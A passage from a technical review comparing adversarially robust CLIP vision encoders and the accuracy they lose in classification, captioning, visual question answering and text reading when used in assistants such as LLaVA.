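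### Overfitting to ImageNet

Wang, Xie and colleagues explain these losses as overfitting to ImageNet. An encoder could overfit to ImageNet's category names or to its pictures, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

The evidence on category names is good, but it concerns only TeCoA. ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred dog breeds but only a few broad types of car and hardly any flowers. TeCoA⁴ keeps 82% of CLIP's accuracy on pets and slightly less than half on cars and flowers. This pattern fits the measurements by Waseda and colleagues, in which TeCoA's training attacks mainly affected the match to class names.

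Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained both methods at 4/255 on COCO, a smaller dataset whose labels cover only 80 kinds of object. On the eleven test datasets they share with the table above, TeCoA averages 54.6% on clean images after training on ImageNet and 40.4% after training on COCO. TeCoA loses more accuracy when it has fewer category names to learn from. PMG-AFT, a variant of TeCoA that also keeps the encoder's outputs close to the original CLIP's, did no better after training on COCO (40.1%).

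FARE trains without category names and is much less sensitive to the training set. It averages 62.6% on the same 11 datasets after training on ImageNet and 58.3% after training on COCO. On car models, it scores 63.8% and 61.9%. The two studies differ in details such as batch size, but their scores for the original CLIP agree to within half a point. Most of FARE's lost accuracy therefore does not seem to depend on whether it trained on ImageNet or COCO.

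ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same categories, is a more direct test of overfitting to pictures. An encoder that had overfitted to the original pictures should do unusually badly on it. In tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, accuracy fell from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 by 5.7 points with OpenAI's CLIP and by 7.4 with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on other web data. It fell by 8.6 points with FARE⁴ and 10.8 with TeCoA⁴, but also by 8.1 with ΔCLIP, which never trained on ImageNet. TeCoA probably overfits to ImageNet's pictures somewhat, while FARE shows little sign of it.

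In the learning-rate experiment on the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, the higher rate slightly raised FARE⁴'s clean accuracy on ImageNet, from 51.1% to 51.7%, and lowered it on other datasets, which is consistent with overfitting. But overfitting cannot explain why FARE⁴ lost more than 10 points on ImageNet, its training dataset, where the original encoder scored 62.2%.

Training on more varied images may not be enough to fix the problem either. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* describes adversarial fine-tuning on image-text pairs from the web. Attacks on the contrastive loss distorted the embeddings enough to damage the encoder, so the method needs extra terms that penalize large shifts in the encoder's outputs. Adding them markedly improved clean accuracy.

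### ΔCLIP on the same datasets and on harder ones

Wang, Xie and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with the fine-tuned encoders on nine of the datasets above, on ImageNet and on five variants of it. ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard classifiers misclassify, and ObjectNet shows household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places. The CLIP in this table takes 336-pixel images, as ΔCLIP does. The attack budget is 4/255, with 1,000 random images per dataset.

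| Dataset | CLIP, clean | OpenCLIP, clean | FARE⁴, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | FARE⁴, attacked | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 35.4 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 66.7 | 23.3 | 49.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 | 46.5 | 23.7 | 46.1 | 2.6 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1 | 84.9 | 80.2 | 91.3 | 40.7 | 81.5 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 | 59.9 | 43.9 | 63.3 | 9.7 | 42.9 |
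| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 68.3 | 30.9 | 57.4 |
| Caltech | 83.4 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 64.0 | 80.4 |
| Cars | 79.4 | 89.6 | 63.8 | 91.7 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 27.2 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 16.3 | 43.8 |
| Textures | 55.7 | 60.5 | 43.8 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 45.4 |
| EuroSAT | 61.4 | 62.3 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| Aircraft | 33.3 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 40.3 | 2.4 | 30.4 |
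| Flowers | 78.2 | 75.6 | 58.0 | 77.0 | 12.2 | 66.8 |
| Pets | 93.6 | 91.9 | 87.1 | 92.1 | 50.8 | 78.6 |
| Average of the 15 | 73.4 | 70.0 | 56.4 | 71.2 | 23.8 | 54.6 |

ΔCLIP beats CLIP on eight of the fifteen datasets and is within two points of it on three more. Its average accuracy under attack is nearly as high as FARE⁴'s on clean images. On cars, the same attack lowers ΔCLIP's accuracy by fewer than four points and FARE⁴'s by more than fifty.

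The four larger gaps are on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, EuroSAT and ImageNet-A. The largest is 31 points, on ImageNet-A, but OpenCLIP scores almost the same as ΔCLIP there without any robust training. Wang, Xie and colleagues note that OpenAI trained CLIP on a private dataset that tends to give good results on benchmarks like ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A gap therefore looks like an effect of training data, not of robust training. OpenCLIP also trails CLIP on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, by more than ΔCLIP does.

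That explanation fails for EuroSAT, where OpenCLIP matches CLIP and ΔCLIP trails both by more than 20 points. Robust encoders do badly on these images whether they were trained on ImageNet, COCO or the web, so EuroSAT is the dataset here where the loss is most likely to be unavoidable. Types of land use may differ in faint colours and textures that a small perturbation can reverse, like the weak features in the toy problem. Alternatively, satellite images may be too rare in all three training sets for an encoder to learn more robust features. Adversarial training on a large set of satellite images could distinguish these explanations, but none of these studies included it.

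ΔCLIP also did best at retrieval, which means finding the photograph that matches a caption or the caption that matches a photograph. The scores are the percentage of searches on clean images that return the right item first.

| Encoder | COCO, find image | COCO, find caption | Flickr30k, find image | Flickr30k, find caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (336 pixels) | 37.1 | 58.0 | 67.3 | 87.4 |
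| TeCoA² | 32.9 | 40.3 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| FARE² | 38.6 | 53.6 | 68.5 | 84.1 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 27.8 | 32.9 | 53.0 | 58.5 |
| FARE⁴ | 34.2 | 45.9 | 54.0 | 77.6 |
| ΔCLIP | 49.2 | 68.4 | 75.5 | 90.7 |

FARE² is slightly better than CLIP at retrieving images and slightly worse at retrieving captions. ΔCLIP's lead of up to 12 points is probably partly due to its training captions, some of which were machine-written. A standard encoder of ΔCLIP's size, trained on the same captions without attacks, might score even higher, so the table doesn't rule out that robust training lowered ΔCLIP's scores.

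### Whether a zero-shot score predicts an assistant's performance

For the encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues tested, classification accuracy predicts assistant performance unless it is measured on ImageNet. This is useful because testing classification takes much less compute than testing an assistant. The table shows how many points each robust encoder gains or loses against CLIP on clean images, in classification and as a plug-in replacement in two assistants. The assistant scores are averages over two captioning and two question-answering datasets.

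| Encoder | ImageNet | 13 other datasets | LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE² | −0.7 | −6.1 | −5.1 | −1.6 |
| FARE⁴ | −4.5 | −12.0 | −11.2 | −5.5 |
| TeCoA² | +5.3 | −13.1 | −14.6 | −6.6 |
| TeCoA⁴ | +0.3 | −18.9 | −21.0 | −11.1 |

Accuracy on the 13 datasets ranks the encoders in the same order as both assistants' scores do. With the original CLIP included, the correlation with LLaVA's scores is 0.99, though this is based on only five encoders. ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide, with a correlation of about −0.2, because it favours TeCoA². The encoders that Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained on COCO show a similar pattern. On clean classification, CLIP averages 76.4%, FARE 58.3%, their own DAFT 57.4% and TeCoA 40.4%. LLaVA's average accuracy on questions falls in the same order, from 55.3% to 48.1%, 47.5% and 43.0%.

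Robust scores are a less reliable guide. At 4/255, TeCoA² classifies 6.5 points more accurately than FARE², but LLaVA scores 1.1 points higher with FARE². Wang, Zhang and colleagues also compared several versions of DAFT's caption loss under attack at 2/255. One version classified more accurately than another (38.4% against 35.2%) but scored 7.2 points lower in captioning (34.0 against 41.2).

The close match on clean images probably depends on these encoders being similar. They all started as the same CLIP model and feed a projector trained on CLIP's vectors, so both tests largely measure how far fine-tuning has moved them from CLIP. Encoders with different origins are harder to rank. AdvXL's largest encoder beats CLIP on clean ImageNet images, yet the AdvXL assistants that Malik and colleagues built wrote worse captions than the CLIP one. ΔCLIP averages 2.2 points below CLIP in the fifteen-dataset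 table, but the assistant built on it did as well as the CLIP assistant or better.

A much larger comparison confirms that classification is only a moderate guide to an assistant's performance. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired each of 70 encoders with each of three small language models and trained all 210 assistants with LLaVA's two-stage recipe. They ranked the encoders by two classification tests that use no text. One trains a simple classifier on the frozen encoder's vectors, and the other labels each image by its nearest neighbours. The rank correlation with the assistants' average score on 11 benchmarks was between 0.48 and 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

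The paper's own method, RAVEL, reached 0.82 to 0.90 without training an assistant. It checks whether images that are close together in the encoder's space have captions that are close together in the language model's space. It compares images patch by patch and evens out the directions in which the vectors vary most. Comparing patches suits LLaVA, which never receives the encoder's summary vector.

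The language model also affects how much of an encoder's accuracy carries over to the assistant. *African or European Swallow?* (2024) tested assistants and their CLIP encoders on the same four-way choices between similar categories. The assistants always did worse than CLIP, by under 10 points on one set of artefacts and by 40 to 50 on Oxford Pets. An encoder could therefore get worse at telling breeds apart without much effect on an assistant that was already failing to use that information.

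*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that when the candidate categories were difficult for CLIP, LLaVA models with the same encoder did substantially better than CLIP, and the choice of language model made a significant difference. Some of CLIP's mistakes evidently come from matching an image to short sentences, not from missing visual information. Robust encoders may lose some of their accuracy for the same reason.

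However, many mistakes do pass from the encoder to the assistant. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found a correlation above 0.7 between CLIP's errors and those of two assistants, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. It also compared CLIP-style models on visual patterns such as an object's orientation. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score better on these patterns, but only up to about 80% accuracy. Above that, ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict the scores.

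## What is lost in captioning and visual question answering

When FARE⁴ replaces the standard CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B, the assistant loses about 11% of its caption score on COCO and 21% on Flickr30k, and about 8% of its accuracy on VQAv2. Schlarmann and colleagues measured these losses in a study that put five encoders in turn into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo 9B and changed nothing else in either assistant.

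### The plug-in swap on ordinary pictures

The evaluation used every available test image to measure clean performance, but only 500 random images per dataset for the slower attacks. LLaVA received its default system prompt and an instruction suited to each task. OpenFlamingo received some context text but no example images. The table reports CIDEr scores for captioning and percent accuracy for VQAv2.

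| Assistant and encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | Flickr30k, clean | Flickr30k, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 77.5 | 1.0 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA, TeCoA² | 98.4 | 30.3 | 57.1 | 15.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 |
| LLaVA, FARE² | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.1 | 17.5 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA, TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 | 35.3 | 48.6 | 19.5 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| LLaVA, FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 40.9 | 61.6 | 22.8 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
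| OpenFlamingo, CLIP | 79.7 | 1.1 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 48.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, TeCoA² | 73.5 | 21.2 | 49.5 | 9.5 | 46.2 | 20.5 |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE² | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.7 | 8.9 | 47.0 | 17.2 |
| OpenFlamingo, TeCoA⁴ | 66.9 | 21.6 | 40.9 | 10.3 | 44.8 | 21.3 |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE⁴ | 74.1 | 22.8 | 51.4 | 10.5 | 46.1 | 21.0 |

The next table expresses the clean losses as percentages of the standard encoder's score.

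| Encoder | LLaVA, COCO | LLaVA, Flickr30k | LLaVA, VQAv2 | OpenFlamingo, COCO | OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE² | 4.8% | 8.3% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| FARE⁴ | 11.3% | 20.5% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| TeCoA² | 14.8% | 26.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% | 17.6% | 4.7% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 23.5% | 37.3% | 15.2% | 16.1% | 31.9% | 7.6% |

The loss is largest on Flickr30k in all eight cases and smallest on VQAv2 in seven of them. OpenFlamingo loses less than LLaVA throughout. It also writes much worse captions to begin with, so it may never have used some of the detail that fine-tuning removes, though no experiment here tests that.

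Other groups have repeated parts of this test. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that FARE⁴ in LLaVA had losses of 12% on COCO, 21% on Flickr30k and 7% on VQAv2, almost the same as in the original study. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured losses of 11%, 31% and 12% with a FARE encoder they had trained on COCO, which did as well as the ImageNet version only on COCO captions.

Hossain and Imteaj's Sim-CLIP study is the exception, reporting that FARE⁴ reduces LLaVA's performance by only 2% on COCO and 3% on Flickr30k. The larger losses are more credible because three other groups found them, and the Sim-CLIP table has other irregularities, described earlier.

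### What survives an attack

With the standard encoder, an attack at 4/255 lowers LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO from 115.5 to 3.1, which means that its captions share almost no informative wording with the human ones. Under the same attack, LLaVA answers none of the VQAv2 questions correctly.

Schlarmann and colleagues used a staged attack like APGD-Ensemble. For captions, it targets each of the five human captions in turn and stops attacking an image once its score falls below 10 on COCO or 2 on Flickr30k. For questions, it uses the five most common human answers and stops attacking an image once its score reaches zero. It then tries to force the answers "Maybe" and "Word", which are wrong for nearly every question.

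The staged attack is much stronger than a single one. On 200 COCO images, it reduced OpenFlamingo with FARE⁴ to 21.7, compared with 55.6 under an earlier attack by two of the same researchers. It also took 40 minutes on average, while the earlier attack took just over five hours.

Under the staged attack, FARE⁴ keeps 35% of the standard encoder's clean score on COCO, 29% on Flickr30k and 41% on VQAv2. The standard encoder keeps almost nothing under attack, so this is a large improvement, but an assistant that answers three in ten questions correctly is not usable.

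Those scores are for perturbations computed against the robust assistant itself. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested COCO images attacked using LLaVA with the standard encoder. On these images, LLaVA scored 115.5 with FARE² and 105.3 with FARE⁴. Both scores are at least as high as the same encoders' clean scores, which is possible because the clean scores come from a larger set of images. FARE² is therefore the better choice against someone who prepares images for the standard CLIP and posts them on the web. It is a weaker choice against someone who knows which encoder the assistant uses, because that person can use the public FARE weights to attack it directly.

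### Why descriptions lose more than short answers

Part of the difference between captioning and question answering comes from the scoring. Changing "train" to "bus" in the caption "A yellow train is parked on the tracks" alters one of the eight single words, two of the seven pairs, three of the six runs of three words and three of the five runs of four. CIDEr averages over the four lengths and gives extra weight to rare words, so one wrong noun can remove a large part of the score, even though a question about the vehicle's colour would still get the right answer.

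The remaining explanations are conjecture, though some evidence fits them. A question directs the assistant to one part of the picture, while writing a caption requires it to choose what matters and get several details right. If an encoder preserved each detail independently with a probability of 95%, a caption with four details would be fully correct only about 81% of the time.

As with the failed adversarial tuning of the standard CLIP assistant, the assistant may also be guessing some answers from the wording of the questions. If so, the percentage loss on VQAv2 understates how much visual information the encoder has lost, because damage to the encoder doesn't affect guessed answers. Asking the same questions with a blank image would show how many the assistant can answer without the picture.

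In experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, replacing LLaVA's vision encoder with FARE lowered accuracy by 12% on VQAv2 but by only 8% on OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. Replacing it with TeCoA lowered accuracy by 20% on VQAv2 and 16% on OKVQA. The language model, which stays the same when the encoder is replaced, supplies more of the answer on OKVQA.

Wang, Xie and colleagues trained their assistants around ΔCLIP, so they had no mismatch between a new encoder and an old projector. When they added adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255, clean scores fell by 17.5% on Flickr30k, 9.6% on COCO and 7.1% on VQAv2. The losses rank in the same order as in the plug-in swap, which suggests that the order comes from the tasks and how they are scored rather than from the mismatch.

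### Typical caption errors

The published sample captions from tests by Schlarmann and colleagues show what the lower scores mean in practice. The table paraphrases some that LLaVA wrote for clean images.

| Standard CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Two horses in the snow | One black horse in the snow | One horse in the snow |
| People in a boat on a river | People pushing a cart with a bench on it | People pulling a sled with a dog in the back |
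| A gloved hand holding a vial of liquid | A person holding a blue object | A person holding a box |
| A hospital bed and a monitor | A television in front of a blue chair | A computer monitor on a table |
| A group of people skiing | A person walking a dog in the snow | A group of people skiing |

Some of these captions are vague ("a blue object"), some give the wrong number of objects, and others replace an object with one that might look similar in outline. The mistakes are worse for unusual scenes, such as the boat, than for common ones. With all three encoders, LLaVA correctly described children playing tennis and a man skiing in a red jacket.

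FARE⁴ does better than TeCoA⁴ but still makes errors. Its captions conflict with the standard encoder's over an object, a place or a number on about half of 12 randomly chosen clean images. The standard encoder's captions can also be less complete. For a picture of a pizza, LLaVA mentioned a can of Pepsi with both robust encoders but not with the standard one.

Attacks produce more serious confusions. On images attacked at 4/255, LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ called a yellow train a bus parked at a gas station and called a horse a black dog, while LLaVA with FARE⁴ named both correctly. But in an example from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, an attack at only 2/255 led LLaVA to describe a construction crane as a giraffe with both FARE and TeCoA. They chose that example to show that their own encoder got it right, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

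Several of the attacked images came from attempts to force an exact sentence, and some captions drifted towards the subject of that sentence. When the target sentence warned that financial markets were crashing, LLaVA with either FARE⁴ or TeCoA⁴ described a skier as a man standing in front of a computer screen. When the target was about vaccine side effects, the "box" in the gloved hand became a syringe. The researchers counted these attacks as failures because the exact sentence never appeared, though the attacks had changed the descriptions.

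Wang, Xie and colleagues scored the captions that LLaVA wrote during both failed and successful attacks. At 4/255, LLaVA never produced the target sentence with any of the robust encoders, but its average CIDEr score was 65.2 with TeCoA⁴, 80.4 with FARE⁴ and 121.1 with ΔCLIP. The test used only 60 images, but the gaps are large enough to show that an assistant can resist an attacker's sentence and still describe the picture badly.

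### Captions and answers from the ΔCLIP assistants

The assistants built on ΔCLIP lose much less than those built on FARE⁴ on the same three datasets. The table gives results from Wang, Xie and colleagues, who used the staged attack on their own random samples of 500 images, so the attacked scores differ somewhat from those in the first table.

| Assistant | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | Flickr30k, clean | Flickr30k, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 |
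|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 78.8 | 2.3 | 71.5 | 0.3 |
| LLaVA, FARE⁴ | 106.8 | 52.8 | 62.6 | 30.0 | 66.4 | 30.5 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 80.0 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 59.6 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 | 104.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 | 73.8 | 64.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 95.4 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.0 |

ΔLLaVA captions attacked images almost as well as LLaVA with FARE⁴ captions clean ones, scoring 62.2 against 62.6 on Flickr30k. Adversarial instruction tuning at 4/255 lowers the COCO score by 3.5 points on clean images and raises it by 4.3 under attack. On VQAv2, it lowers the clean score by one point and raises the score under attack by 5.3. Tuning at 8/255 is a poor choice against attacks at 4/255, because Δ²LLaVA⁸ scores below ΔLLaVA on both caption sets, with or without an attack.

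### Reasoning and perception tests

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested LLaVA on ScienceQA, using the roughly 10,000 multiple-choice science questions that come with a picture. LLaVA answered 64.5% correctly with the standard encoder, 63.4% with FARE², 62.3% with FARE⁴, 61.1% with TeCoA² and 59.9% with TeCoA⁴. They conclude that robust fine-tuning with FARE does not weaken an assistant's ability to reason.

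The test is too insensitive to support such a broad conclusion. TeCoA⁴ lowers LLaVA's COCO score by nearly a quarter but its score on this test by only 7%. Each question comes with a written explanation of the concept involved and a list of possible answers, so the language model can often answer using little of the image.

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on clean images. GQA contains compositional questions, such as how objects relate to each other. VizWiz contains photographs and questions from blind people. The perception part of MME has two yes-or-no questions about each picture and gives extra credit only if both answers are right, so an assistant that always answers yes scores 500 out of 2,000.

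| Assistant | VQAv2, validation set | GQA | ScienceQA, images | VizWiz | MME, perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP at 336 pixels | 76.6 | 62.0 | 69.6 | 54.1 | 1511.3 |
| LLaVA, TeCoA⁴ | 62.9 | 53.6 | 65.3 | 55.7 | 1186.5 |
| LLaVA, FARE⁴ | 67.8 | 56.1 | 67.6 | 55.4 | 1292.8 |
| ΔLLaVA | 75.9 | 61.8 | 68.0 | 52.2 | 1441.5 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 74.1 | 59.8 | 67.5 | 53.9 | 1399.0 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 69.4 | 57.1 | 67.0 | 53.8 | 1325.5 |

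FARE⁴ loses 3% on ScienceQA, 10% on GQA and 14% on MME. The loss is larger on tests that depend more on what is in the picture. ΔLLaVA loses a noticeable amount only on MME, about 5%.

ΔLLaVA trails the standard encoder in every column, though by less than one point on VQAv2 and GQA. In the earlier captioning and question-answering table, ΔLLaVA led by 3.3 points on VQAv2. The baseline probably explains the difference, because the earlier table lists the standard encoder as plain ViT-L/14, while this one lists the version that takes 336-pixel images, as ΔCLIP does. The standard encoder's VQAv2 score is 5.1 points higher here, while the other assistants' scores differ by at most 1.4 points between the two tables. A loss of about a point on most tests still supports the claim of "little-to-no" cost, but not a claim that ΔLLaVA is better than the ordinary assistant.

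On VizWiz, unlike the other benchmarks, LLaVA scores slightly higher with FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ than with the standard encoder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a larger gain, from 38.8% with CLIP to 42.6% with FARE and 42.5% with TeCoA. But Malik and colleagues measured a difference of only 0.1 points between CLIP and FARE⁴, and Hossain and Imteaj found FARE⁴ slightly worse.

Robust encoders may gain on VizWiz because many of its questions cannot be answered from the photograph, and the correct response is to say so. An assistant that receives less detail may say so more often and score higher. This explanation is likelier than the encoder coping better with the blurred or badly framed pictures that blind photographers often take. In the 2025 tests with snow, blur and noise, FARE⁴ lost more of its caption score than CLIP as the corruption grew worse. Counting how often each assistant says a question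 cannot be answered would test the explanation. If it is right, the gain on VizWiz does not mean that the assistant sees better.

### Whether a larger language model compensates

The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 uses the same CLIP encoder as the 7-billion version. If a stronger language model could fill in what a robust encoder loses, the larger version's scores should fall less when a robust encoder replaces the original. The table shows how many points scores drop on clean images with each encoder, calculated from the results Schlarmann and colleagues report.

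| Encoder | COCO, 7B | COCO, 13B | Flickr30k, 7B | Flickr30k, 13B | VQAv2, 7B | VQAv2, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE² | 5.6 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 13.1 | 17.7 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| TeCoA² | 17.1 | 19.7 | 20.4 | 19.1 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 27.2 | 30.9 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 11.3 | 11.4 |

The two sizes of assistant lose nearly the same amount on Flickr30k and VQAv2, but the larger one loses more on COCO. With the standard encoder it scores 3.6 points higher than the smaller one there, but with FARE⁴ it scores a point lower (101.4 against 102.4). The larger assistant's lead on COCO seems to have come from details that FARE⁴ no longer passes on.

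This is a narrow test, since both language models belong to the Vicuna family and one is less than twice the size of the other. Both also receive the image through a projector trained on the original CLIP's vectors, so a larger model has no better access to information the projector distorts. Schlarmann and colleagues did not attack the 13B assistant because of the computation required, so their results don't show whether a larger language model helps with attacked images.

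## What is lost in reading text inside images

A robust encoder reduces a model's ability to read text in images more than its ability to write captions or answer general questions. Replacing the standard encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B with FARE⁴ lowers accuracy on TextVQA from 37.1% to 27.6%, a relative loss of 26%, and lowers the caption score on COCO by 11%. With TeCoA⁴, TextVQA accuracy falls to 20.7%, a relative loss of 44%, and the COCO score falls by 24%.

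### TextVQA and the machine-read hint

TextVQA (2019) contains about 45,000 questions on 28,000 photographs of things like shop signs, packaging and sports shirts. A typical question asks for the brand of a bottle or the number on a player's back. The assistant has to find the right text, read it and usually copy it out. Under exact-match scoring, an answer with one wrong character normally gets no credit. If errors were independent, an assistant that misreads one character in twenty would get only about 70% of seven-letter names right.

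Some evaluators run text-recognition software on the photograph first and paste the words it finds into the prompt as a hint. LLaVA's own evaluation does this, and Liu and colleagues reported 58.2% for the 7B model. Wang and colleagues, who trained ΔCLIP, measured 46.1% for LLaVA with the same encoder and image size. Both groups reported 62.0 on GQA, which requires no reading, so the hint probably accounts for most of the 12-point difference.

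Pasting the words from an image into the prompt as a hint can hide damage to the encoder, since the language model can pick the answer from those words. The standard encoder scores between 37% and 46% in the robustness studies, which suggests that the studies left the hint out. If so, the scores measure what the encoder can read without help, but they aren't comparable with published scores that include the hint.

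### Losses after a plug-in swap

Schlarmann and colleagues tested three assistants on clean TextVQA images. Each loss is a percentage of the standard encoder's score.

| Encoder | LLaVA 7B | Loss | LLaVA 13B | Loss | OpenFlamingo 9B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.1 | | 39.1 | | 23.8 | |
| FARE² | 31.9 | 14% | 33.8 | 14% | 21.6 | 9% |
| FARE⁴ | 27.6 | 26% | 29.0 | 26% | 18.6 | 22% |
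| TeCoA² | 24.1 | 35% | 25.6 | 35% | 16.6 | 30% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 20.7 | 44% | 22.0 | 44% | 15.4 | 35% |

All twelve losses are larger than the corresponding loss on Flickr30k, the caption dataset where performance drops most. The two sizes of LLaVA lose the same share, so a larger language model does not make up for information the encoder loses, since general knowledge is little help in working out a price or a licence plate.

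Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA 7B answers 10.9% of the questions correctly with FARE⁴ and none with the standard encoder. In exchange, robust fine-tuning lowers accuracy on ordinary images by about ten points.

### Image size and robust training

Part of the loss could come from smaller images rather than robust training. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on 224-pixel images, which give 256 patches instead of LLaVA-1.5's usual 576. In a square photograph 1,000 pixels wide, a letter 40 pixels tall shrinks to 13 pixels at LLaVA-1.5's usual image size, about the height of one patch, and to 9 pixels at the 224-pixel size.

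The two sets of results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect of image size. LLaVA scores 37.0% with the plain ViT-L/14, presumably the 224-pixel version, and 46.1% with the 336-pixel one. Assistants whose encoders stayed the same also gained one to two points, so the test conditions differ a little between the two sets. After allowing for that, the larger image adds seven or eight points to LLaVA's score with the standard encoder.

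FARE⁴ scores 27.1% in the second set, 19 points below the 336-pixel encoder. If seven or eight of those points come from image size, the other 11 or 12 come from robust fine-tuning.

In their June 2026 study, Malik and colleagues removed the mismatch in image size by retraining FARE⁴ at 336 pixels. On 500 TextVQA questions, LLaVA scored 31.0% with this encoder and 42.9% with the standard one. The gap of 12 points, a relative drop of 28%, agrees with the estimate above. Image size therefore affects reading considerably, but it does not explain why robust encoders read worse. A developer who replaces the 336-pixel CLIP with the published FARE⁴ encoder loses about 41% of the assistant's reading accuracy, because both the lower resolution and the robust training reduce it.

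Sim-CLIP⁴ scored only 24.9% in the same comparison, although its COCO caption score was within two points of FARE⁴'s. Sim-CLIP's training lets the encoder drift from the original CLIP, which may harm reading more than captioning. But Sim-CLIP⁴'s scores match those in the group's 2025 study to two decimal places, so they may not come from an encoder newly trained at 336 pixels.

### Whether robust training blurs the letters

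One explanation is that letter strokes are fine detail, which a small perturbation can alter. The difference between a "c" and an "e" takes up a few pixels, and an encoder that learns to ignore small changes might ignore that difference too. None of these studies tests this hypothesis directly.

The simplest form of the hypothesis is doubtful. Two printed letters usually differ in a few places by more than an attack within the budget can change. At 4/255, an attacker can darken the background by 4 steps and lighten a stroke by 4, which narrows the difference by 8 steps, while black print on white paper starts with a difference of more than 200. Only faint text, or strokes so thin that they blend into the background when the software shrinks the photograph, could disappear this way.

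Some results fit the hypothesis. FARE's reading loss rises from 14% to 26% when the training budget doubles. ΔLLaVA keeps 70% of its TextVQA accuracy under attack at 4/255, compared with 78% to 83% of its scores on the two caption sets and VQAv2. But LLaVA with FARE⁴ keeps about the same share on TextVQA as on COCO (39% and 40%).

If the hypothesis is right, robust encoders should fail first on small or faint text and do nearly as well as CLIP on large signs. Sorting the TextVQA questions by letter height and contrast would test this without any new training.

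### Reading after web-scale pretraining

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from encoders trained on attacked web images from the start. Wang and colleagues measured 45.1% on clean TextVQA images with ΔCLIP and 46.1% with the 336-pixel CLIP, so robust training reduced ΔCLIP's ability to read only slightly. The June 2026 study by Malik and colleagues compares more encoders, again on clean images and 500 questions.

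| Encoder | Adversarial training data | TextVQA | Loss on TextVQA | Loss on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 42.9 | | |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | web | 42.3 | 1% | none |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web | 39.0 | 9% | 1% |
| FARE⁴ | ImageNet | 31.0 | 28% | 10% |
| AdvXL-G | web, then ImageNet | 22.6 | 47% | 11% |
| AdvXL-H | web, then ImageNet | 21.0 | 51% | 12% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 9.8 | 77% | 36% |

AdvXL-H, which differs from AdvXLCLIP-H in its final ImageNet stage, reads text in images half as well. Its COCO caption score is only 13% lower, so the ImageNet stage harms reading far more than it harms descriptions of everyday scenes.

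A likely reason is that web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as a brand or a book title, so reading those words helps an encoder match images to captions. Training on ImageNet doesn't reward reading in this way, since an encoder can recognize a wine bottle without reading its label. If ignoring the lettering makes classification under attack easier, training will favour ignoring it.

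This suggests that most of the reading loss happens during adversarial training on a narrow dataset, and that an encoder can resist perturbations without losing as much. But the comparison has no control for ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, which might erase the ability to read just as thoroughly without any attacks. If the two encoders take images of different sizes, that could also explain some of the gap.

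In their 2025 study, Malik and colleagues measured 24.3% accuracy on TextVQA with AdvXL-G alone. Adding the standard CLIP beside it raised accuracy to 46.2%, slightly above the 44.1% with CLIP alone. The language model could evidently use text when the visual tokens contained it, so the information had been lost in AdvXL-G. Under a single APGD run at 4/255, the pair was again weaker, scoring 9.0% against 16.0% for AdvXL-G alone.

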